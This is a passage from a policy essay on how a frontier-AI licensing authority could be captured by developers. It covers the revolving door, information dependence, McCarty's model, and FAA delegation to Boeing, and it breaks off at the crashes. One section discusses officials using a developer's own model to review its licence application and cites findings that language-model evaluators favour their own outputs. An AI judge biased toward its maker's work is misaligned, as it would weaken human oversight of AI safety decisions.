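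5. If they make their own restraint depend on getting these things, their real aim is regulatory capture.

The first premise is too strong. Google also builds some of the most advanced American models, and in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer that paused alone could lose its lead within months. The premise also weakens the conclusion, because two companies whose lead is already growing have less need for a government barrier to protect it.

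Either company could slow down alone, but Sacks told them to "agree" not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law exists to examine such agreements between leading competitors to hold back a product. According to Lawfare, the law might condemn a joint pause, so the companies may be sincere in asking for an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow one for certain conversations about safety, and officials would need to stop those conversations from spreading to prices or product launches.

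The third premise has some force, but lawsuits can't deter a company from risking damage it couldn't pay for. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Kahn, so a $1 trillion disaster would cost more than the whole company was worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a standard reason for adding safety regulation to liability.

Amodei's later position on the fourth premise contradicts Sacks's. Part 2 would leave existing liability in place, and following the new rules would not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with Amodei on this. Even so, Amodei favours liability based on fault, and a developer could cite its licence in court as evidence that it had been careful. The European Union's rules, which Constantin contrasts with an approval process, apply strict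 liability to standalone software from 9 December, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named.

### Who would gain from slower progress

Whether the proposals would create a moat depends on whom they burden. According to Kahn, Sacks had already claimed in August that Amodei wanted rules only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei, replying on X to another critic, the investor Gavin Baker, said Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the frontier companies and helped smaller competitors. He cited SB 53's revenue threshold and lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and said the right rules could leave room for open-weight models. Sacks then warned that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues of models awaiting approval. The simplest version of the charge, that licensing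 would crush start-ups with paperwork, would be wrong if legislators kept the exemptions Amodei described.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes a version of the argument that is harder to answer. The leading developers spend heavily on training because each fears that another will overtake it. If a regulator slowed all of them, each could spend less without losing its place. A size threshold would not prevent this. The article compares Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to organise industries under government supervision, and his plan also exempted small firms, with fewer than 50 employees.

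The comparison has limits. Exempt challengers could keep advancing while the leaders waited, so the leaders might lose their lead. But a challenger that reached the frontier would come under the same restrictions, so it might catch up but would struggle to get ahead. The savings would also matter less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, whose losses were growing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Chinese developers would get no comparable exemption from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and some of their cheap open-weight models compete directly with Anthropic's. Amodei defends restrictions on China on security grounds, but they would also help Anthropic commercially.

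Karpf's politics are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, and he wants the government to regulate the industry more strictly. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has, so the competitors would bear most of the burden of changing.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to work such as safety, on top of several dozen it had already moved. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. This meets part of Sacks's challenge to slow down first, although Anthropic continued to ask for legislation. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to delay its own product before any law required its rivals to do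 the same. But Anthropic can reverse these measures at any time, and the wait it is testing is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose.

### Developers that have fought AI laws

Many leading developers have opposed regulation, which suggests that they do not generally see it as a moat. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in September Axios reported that the company was putting tens of millions of dollars into a political committee to oppose state AI legislation. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it would give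 $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

The split has since narrowed. By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, broadly agreed on a framework that included outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Stigler's theory could explain this, since the companies now have much larger revenues to protect. The summer's security scares could explain it equally well, because they made regulation likely and gave every developer a reason to try to shape it.

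The money spent against AI laws is good evidence that much of the industry did not expect to profit from strict regulation. It is weaker evidence against corrosive capture, because a company that spends millions to prevent a strict law would also benefit from a weak one, particularly if a weak federal law replaced stricter state laws. A developer that opposed an authority's creation could still try to influence it later, as Olney advised the railroads to do with the commission they disliked.

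## The revolving door between regulator and industry

A developer can influence an authority by hiring its officials, and an authority that needs people who understand frontier models will often recruit them from the developers. Wei and colleagues' framework groups this revolving door with donations and gifts as ways to shape policymakers' incentives. But the prospect of a job in industry can make an official either more lenient or stricter, and some officials favour a company only because they used to work there.

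An official might have worked for one developer, Alder, hope to work next for another, Birch, and also review models from a third, Cedar. If officials trade leniency for jobs, she will go easy on Birch, especially as she prepares to leave. If employers want skilled people, she has a reason to be strict with all three companies, because an executive at Birch who sees her find a flaw in Cedar's model may want to hire her. If she is loyal to her old colleagues, she will favour Alder from her first day, though perhaps less as they leave.

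Former employees aren't always loyal to the company they left. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, and would probably have been a harsh judge of the company's models. He left two months before his shares vested (became his to keep), and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, 2026). A colleague who stayed until her shares vested and then joined a licensing authority would lose money from a strict decision about Anthropic, unless she sold the shares first. American criminal law already forbids federal officials, without a waiver, to work on matters that affect their own shares or a company they are negotiating a job with, but it doesn't cover officials who hope for a job that nobody has yet discussed.

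### Laffont and Tirole's model

Dal Bó's model, in which a firm pays an agency to keep quiet, follows one in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1991 paper by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. In their version, the agency sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot invent proof but can hide it, so when it reports nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether it found nothing or hid what it found. For an AI authority, the proof would be evidence that an AI model is dangerous.

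Laffont and Tirole include the hope of a future job among the things a firm can offer officials, along with bribes and friendship. Rewarding officials for honest reports costs the public money, because the reward must be worth at least as much to them as staying silent. The legislature can instead weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs. The firm then has less profit to protect, so a report would do it less damage, but it also becomes less efficient.

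A hypothetical official earns $200,000 a year. A developer would pay her $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares each year, which is $3.2 million more over four years. She finds a test result that would delay the developer's next model. Her chance of a job offer is 10% if she reports the result and 30% if she leaves it out. The expected value of her silence is therefore 20% of $3.2 million, or $640,000, which is more than three years of her current salary.

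She might also be caught. If exposure would cost her $2 million in lost earnings and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected penalty is $400,000, and she is still $240,000 better off staying silent. To offset that, the legislature would have to pay her at least $240,000 for reporting or raise the chance of exposure to 32%. If the shares doubled in value, silence would be worth $1.12 million before any penalty. So even an authority that matched laboratory salaries might be outbid after a good year for AI shares.

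The bargain is cheap for the developer. Hiring the official costs it $4 million over four years and gets it a useful employee, while a 60-day delay in the earlier hypothetical application cost the leading developer about $1.1 billion in sales. However, the official cannot enforce the bargain. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency and the firm will both honor a secret deal, but a developer could benefit from her silence and then hire someone else. It would have a reason to keep its word only if other officials were watching how it treated her.

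The outcome also depends on which officials the developer prefers to hire. If it wants people who can find hard problems, her chance of an offer might be 30% if she reports the result and 10% if she doesn't. Staying silent would then cost her an expected $640,000, so the same difference in pay would make her stricter. The model does not show which hiring preference is more realistic.

### Evidence of leniency

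Patent examiners are a useful comparison because, like licensing officials, they approve or reject individual applications. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found from the office's records that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents were of lower quality, as measured by citations from later patents.

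This is good evidence that the examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs. They also favoured other possible employers, which would not be explained by a firm hiring examiners who happened to like its applications. It is weaker evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the examiners could have been hoping for jobs without the law firms trying to influence them.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found a similar pattern among analysts at credit rating agencies, who sometimes take jobs with companies they rate. The study compared each departing analyst's rating of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company, before and during the period leading up to the move. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered. If the analysts had known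 something good about the future employer that other agencies had missed, their ratings should have become more informative, but they became less so. Rating agencies are private companies, so the study shows how individual analysts respond to a possible job, but not how public officials do.

### Evidence of strictness and expertise

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, appear to have been tougher enforcers, on the whole, when they later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) reported this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, which traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by outcomes such as the damages collected and whether the SEC named the chief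 executive as a defendant. They also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The main result fits the idea that officials are strict to impress future employers, but able lawyers may also win tougher outcomes and get better job offers without thinking about their next job. The nature of the work may explain much of the difference from patent examiners. A trial lawyer's victories are public, and a defence firm can sell clients the services of someone who used to beat firms like it, whereas a patent examiner impresses hardly anyone by rejecting a weak application.

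*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used a large collection of online CVs to track the flow of workers between banks and federal and state banking regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left for industry when enforcement was weak. The researchers thought the pattern fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules.

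Regulatory schooling could still harm the public, because it gives officials a reason to make rules complicated. If former staff of an AI authority were the only people who understood its application process, they could charge more for their help. The leading developers could afford to hire them more easily than a start-up could, so the complexity would favour incumbents even if no official treated them leniently. However, Lucca and colleagues' state-level figures are too coarse to rule out that some individual officials traded leniency for jobs.

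*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk, drawn from both market prices and balance sheets, fell in the quarter after the firms hired someone from their regulators. It did not find that regulators had been softer on their future employers before being hired. This supports the view that firms hire former regulators for their expertise, although a firm might also hire one because it has already decided to take fewer risks.

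Together, the studies suggest that job prospects make officials lenient in routine decisions that few people see, and strict in public contests. Much of an AI licensing authority's work would be more like patent examination than a trial. An official would decide how many days to spend testing a model, or whether to mention an ambiguous result, and outsiders might never hear about these choices.

None of the five studies can observe the hidden proof in Laffont and Tirole's model. The SEC study covers only cases the agency brought, so a complaint that a lawyer buried would not appear in it. Comparisons between people who left and people who stayed can also miss leniency that both groups share. If every official at an agency hoped for a job in industry but only one in ten got one, they might all be equally lenient, and the comparison would show no difference.

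The studies also offer almost no evidence on loyalty to a past employer, because they cover officials who were leaving government or had already left. This is a serious gap for AI because governments have recruited much of their technical leadership from the developers.

### Movement between AI developers and government

In 2024 the Commerce Department announced that Paul Christiano would head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. He had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. She oversaw agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Anthropic has since identified her in announcements as its head of beneficial deployments.

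Kelly's move is the closest AI example of an official joining a company she had dealt with in government, but it is not evidence that she favoured Anthropic. OpenAI signed a similar agreement, and both were voluntary. Repeating the patent study would require comparing how the institute treated the two companies' models on similar evidence. But the institute has tested few models, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

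Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also hired people who worked for the developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously worked on governance at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute while prime minister in 2023, moved in the other direction, taking advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give his pay to charity.

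Dean Ball worked on the administration's AI Action Plan as a senior White House policy adviser and left in August 2025, a month after the plan was published, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. About ten months later he took a job at OpenAI, as Page (2026) reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has spent heavily to oppose strict AI laws. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he planned to leave by the end of the month.

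Some people advise the government while keeping their positions in industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as AI czar under a status that limited him to 130 days of service, not necessarily consecutive, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Ethics waivers let him work on AI while he kept some related investments. The presidential council he now co-chairs includes Mark Zuckerberg, who can advise the president while running Meta and would not be affected by a rule about what officials do after leaving government.

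### The dismissal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, confirms that the government hired and fired a director within days but gives no reason.

Accounts differ on why the administration dropped Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, while officials told the Daily Signal that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose someone else. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for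 Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary for an explanation in August. Khanna (2026) wrote that "many believe" hostility towards Anthropic was behind the decision, but offered no new evidence.

The Post's version is plausible, because the administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If it is right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular rather than to experience at AI labs in general. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence of whether the administration was worried about capture, but it raises the question of whether an authority should exclude people who have worked for the developers.

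Ball thinks the dismissal left the government ignorant about frontier AI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written soon after he joined OpenAI, he said that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. He argued that officials without a safety standard would refuse every request to release a model, and that they lacked the expertise to write a good standard quickly. On this view, an ignorant authority would be more likely to obstruct developers than to favour them.

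OpenAI, Ball's new employer, had an interest in that argument because the government was restricting the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the time. Ball also seems to have overstated the shortage. Christiano was still at CAISI, which Transformer says is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Ball cited reports that CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, but Transformer's two sources said the centre had continued its testing and research.

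Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, but had never worked at a frontier developer. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). CAISI had little influence over the decisions on Mythos during his tenure, but a director from a frontier developer might not have done better. Transformer blames CAISI's weak position on its lack of money and legal authority, which would also have constrained Burns.

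The British institute offers some evidence that former laboratory staff can be useful critics of their old employers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. Leung and Irving's years at OpenAI evidently did not stop their institute from finding flaws in OpenAI's model. However, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so the difference may have little to do with recruitment. AISI also can't refuse a licence. A developer usually benefits when a tester finds a flaw it can fix before release, and a former colleague may find it easier to report such a flaw than to recommend blocking the release.

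A ban on hiring former laboratory staff would address loyalty to a past employer but not the hope of a future job in industry. An official who had never worked for a developer could still want to, and might have more to gain than Burns, who had just left a job at Anthropic. The ban would also exclude people who had shown they would accept government pay, although some of them might plan to return to industry with better connections.

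A narrower rule could require recruits to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about recent employers. This would work well for a junior evaluator, whose colleagues could take over one company's applications. It would be awkward for a director, because there are so few leading developers. A rule covering every past employer would have barred Burns from decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving Google as the only one of the three leading American developers whose models he could judge. A rule covering only the previous year, as the ordinary federal rule on impartiality does, would have barred him from decisions about Anthropic but not OpenAI.

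Cooling-off periods and higher pay could make officials less tempted by a future job in the industry. But an authority that refused to hire from AI developers would still need to know how they train their models and where testers should look for dangerous abilities. Much of that knowledge is unpublished, so officials would have to ask the companies they were licensing.

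## Dependence on the developers' knowledge

Officials who don't want a job in industry may still make the decisions a developer wants if most of what they know about its model came from that developer. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has explained how this can happen when officials have more information than they can process. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, has explained how it can also happen when they cannot get the information they need.

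### Too much information

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) takes its main examples from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. American law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, but does not limit their length. Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the length of a lawyer's brief and even its font size.

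A wealthy company can send the agency huge amounts of technical argument, follow up with calls and meetings, and ask for changes after the agency publishes a rule. Public interest groups cannot afford to read it all, and they struggle to interest their donors in such obscure disputes, so some drop out. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces lawsuits mainly from industry. It may not give in on every point, but it will probably change some of its choices. Wagner thinks staff short of time may even be relieved when industry writes the rule for them.

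She argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the company isn't trying to overwhelm them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would exclude the unintended version, but that version could harm the public just as much.

A licence application could cause the same problem. Suppose a developer files 20,000 pages of test records, and five reviewers each read 100 pages a day, so that they need 40 working days to finish. If they have only 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, they will read just over half. They would probably start with the developer's summary, which would influence what they looked for in the rest. The authority could limit the length of applications, or require developers to put their most worrying results first. But outside critics could give it little help, because much of the application would be secret.

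There is little evidence so far that AI companies flood the public record. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups in the comments that Tran and colleagues studied. Withholding information may be the greater danger, and Wagner also lists secrecy among the barriers that keep others from taking part.

### McCarty's argument

McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) starts from the debate over how to regulate banks after the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, while opponents of intervention wanted to do little more than spare taxpayers the cost of bank failures. The Dodd-Frank Act was a compromise that left the industry's basic structure alone but gave regulators more power and capacity to monitor it. A licensing authority for frontier AI would be a similar compromise, and would work only if its officials understood what they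 were monitoring.

McCarty's later paper, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), uses a formal model to explain why they might not. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different policies would do. The agency doesn't, and finds it very hard to develop its own expertise.
3. The agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so it depends on the firm's willingness to make them.
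4. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants.
5. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will exploit the results.

The agency can either defer to the firm or make rules without knowing their effects. A calculation much cruder than McCarty's model shows why an honest agency might defer. Suppose an authority sets the strictness of a model's safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100, and the harm from a wrong setting is the square of the error. The right setting is either 30 or 70, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. If the authority guesses 50, it will be wrong by 20 points either way, and the harm will be 400. If it lets the developer choose, and the developer always picks a setting 10 points too low, the harm will be 100.

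The authority should therefore defer unless the developer's setting is more than 20 points too low. So the developer can get up to 20 points of leniency from officials who care only about the public. If the subject were more complex, and the right setting could be 10 or 90, the developer could get up to 40. This leniency is a simple example of the benefits that McCarty found firms earn from their expertise. Philip Wallach calls these benefits "expertise rents" in a review for The New Rambler that discusses the 2014 chapter.

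Even limited expertise would help the authority. If its staff could estimate the right setting to within 5 points, the authority would do better to decide for itself than to allow the developer more than 5 points of leniency. The staff would be useful even if the authority usually accepted the developer's proposal.

The fifth step is particularly worrying for AI safety. A developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities in its own model may find evidence that would lead a strict authority to refuse a licence, so it has a reason to look less hard. According to Wallach, McCarty's model implies that a legislature might even prefer an agency sympathetic to the firms. The authority could instead require particular tests, but its officials would have to know which ones.

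Wallach questions McCarty's assumptions that an agency could learn the true effects of a rule if it spent enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause. The second assumption seems especially doubtful for frontier AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued in Hyperdimensional that developers can only find out which safeguards work through large-scale use by the public.

If developers are ignorant too, the authority has less reason to defer to them. Suppose the developer in the calculation still prefers a setting 10 points too low, but its estimate of the right setting is also off by 20 points, too high as often as too low. The average harm from deferring rises to 500, so the authority would do better to guess 50.

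### What the authority would need

The authority would not depend on developers equally for everything.

| What it needs | Who mainly holds it | Could it manage without the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer | Only after the release of an open-weight model |
| Internal test results | The developer | Partly, by repeating the tests |
| Details of training data and methods | The developer | Hardly at all |
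| Records of how people use the model | The developer | Partly, from incident reports |
| Computing power for tests | Developers and cloud companies | Yes, if the government buys its own |
| Knowledge of threats | Intelligence agencies, and developers that see attempted misuse | To a large extent |
| Skilled staff | Mostly private companies | Yes, but hiring and training them takes time |

The government's main advantage is its knowledge of threats. Executive Order 14409 directs national security agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This arrangement makes the government less dependent on developers, but no outsider with technical expertise can catch the agency's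 mistakes.

Access to the models is much weaker. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies grant it at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An evaluator has a reason not to offend a developer that could refuse access to the next model. The non-disclosure agreement may also prevent the evaluator from telling the public what it found.

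The executive order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before first releasing them to selected "trusted partners". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar limit in July for an industry-funded standards body. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but review would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Mandatory review would give the body much more leverage, but its evaluators would still have only a month. Developers have a strong reason to keep reviews short because, as Ball points out, they recover a large part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release.

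Nguyen and colleagues would put access and several years of funding in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models that the company uses only internally. Without access to these models, the authority would know little about the systems that might pose the earliest risks.

The American and British governments have spent very different amounts on people who could use such access. In 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. Even the British sum is small compared with the cost of a single frontier training run.

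### Tests that settle little

The authority would need a reliable test for every danger before it could run the tests itself and largely ignore the developer's opinion. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. One problem is that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them.

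Suppose last year's model solved 98 of the 100 hacking tasks in a test, and this year's solves 99. The authority can't tell from these scores whether the new model is barely better at hacking or far more dangerous. If the developer has harder tests of its own, it knows more than the authority and can choose which results to emphasise.

Safeguards are also hard to measure. Suppose evaluators ask a model for help with a weapon 300 times, and it refuses every time. They can say with 95% confidence only that it would help in fewer than about 1% of similar attempts. If criminals made 100,000 such attempts, the model might still help them nearly 1,000 times. The evaluators would need about 30,000 refusals in a row to lower the limit to one in 10,000. These estimates also assume that criminals ask in the same ways as the evaluators, but criminals would look for ways that work. An authority with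 a small staff and 30 days might have to use the developer's figures.

Nguyen and colleagues complain that test results often leave out this kind of uncertainty. They want officials to certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a single day. This approach suits systems that change after release, but it would make the authority rely even more on the developer's own records.

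### Reviewing a developer with its own model

An authority with 20,000 pages to read would be tempted to use AI. A good model could summarise the application in an hour and flag contradictions that a tired reviewer would miss, which would make it much less effective for a company to flood the authority with documents. But the most capable models come from the companies that the authority would license. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of some of these models for $1.

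Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer in the earlier example, applies for a licence, and officials use Alder's previous model to review the application. If the model runs on Alder's servers, Alder might be able to see the officials' questions and learn what worries them. If officials come to rely on the model, Alder could raise its price or withdraw it during a dispute. The model might also share its successor's blind spots and miss the flaws that matter most.

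The model might also be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to prefer summaries they had written themselves, and that the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. If Alder's staff used the same model to draft the application, it might judge the draft too favourably. Rating short summaries is much simpler than reviewing a safety case, so the size of any such bias in a licensing decision is unknown. Even if the bias affected every application, it might not count as capture, because it could arise without anyone at Alder intending it.

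Using a rival's model would avoid these problems, but the rival would gain if Alder's application failed. An open-weight model running on government computers would keep the officials' questions private, though it might be less capable. The authority could also plant known flaws in old applications and check which models found them. If Alder's model found 45 of 50 flaws in its rivals' applications but only 30 of 50 in Alder's, officials would have good reason to stop using it to review Alder's applications.

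### Agencies with their own expertise

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is evidence that McCarty's problem is not inevitable. Drug companies run the trials and hold the data, but the FDA's statisticians can reanalyse the raw results. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, attributes the agency's strength to its control over market entry. A company that withholds evidence cannot sell its drug, and the FDA can ban people from the industry for falsifying records. An AI authority that could only block models would have less leverage over a developer that withheld evidence than the FDA has over a drug company.

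The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to provide unpublished information for a general study of an industry, even if it is not investigating a particular offence. An AI authority with this power could learn about the developers' methods before it had to decide on an application, although its officials would still have to know what to ask for.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar described three cases in which public health agencies imposed rules despite organised opposition from industry. He attributed their success to their hard-won reputations for neutral scientific competence. Wallach thinks Cuéllar was too quick to assume that the rules served the public. But even if some were mistaken, the agencies were evidently able to act against the industry's wishes.

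Such expertise has made the FDA less dependent on companies' judgement, but it is expensive, and the agency pays for it partly with fees from those companies. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that these fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, and the companies negotiate with the agency over how the money is used.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not need the developers' money. The government still could not test a model that a developer refused to provide.

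AISI's success in finding flaws in the developers' models suggests that a new body can become competent within a few years, but AISI needed generous funding, recruits from the developers and the developers' cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government. Those students would take years to train, while an authority would have to start reviewing models at once. Until it had enough staff, the authority might let the developers' employees do some of the certification, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

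## Delegated certification: the FAA and Boeing

Under delegated certification, a regulator authorises a firm's own employees to determine whether its products meet the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, relies heavily on this arrangement. Its best-known failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators later published many of Boeing's internal emails and test results, so outsiders can compare what the company knew with what its regulator knew.

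### How the FAA delegates

Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appointed and directly supervised individual designees, many of them engineers whom manufacturers employed and paid. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates to a company instead of to named people. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Boeing could then select and manage its own "authorised representatives", while the FAA supervised the unit they worked in.

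A travel blog, View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, describes the division of labour. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to the delegated unit, whose members decide whether the data show that the aircraft complies with the rules. Those members legally represent the FAA, even though Boeing employs and pays them. The FAA writes the safety standards, decides which tasks to delegate and audits the unit. It also issues three main kinds of certificate, or lets the company issue them:

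- A type certificate confirms that a design meets the regulations.
- A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can keep building aircraft that match the design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

The 737 MAX crashes resulted from a flaw in the design, which the FAA had approved with an amended type certificate. Boeing later lost and regained powers over a different approval, the airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft.

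### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so repeatedly.

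The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a flight simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

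Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

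Boeing had originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version with more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. According to the House committee, it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also failed to repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

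Some people at Boeing noticed the danger. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted them and the FAA never heard about them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had helped approve the redesign, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known at the time that MCAS used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

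### The two crashes

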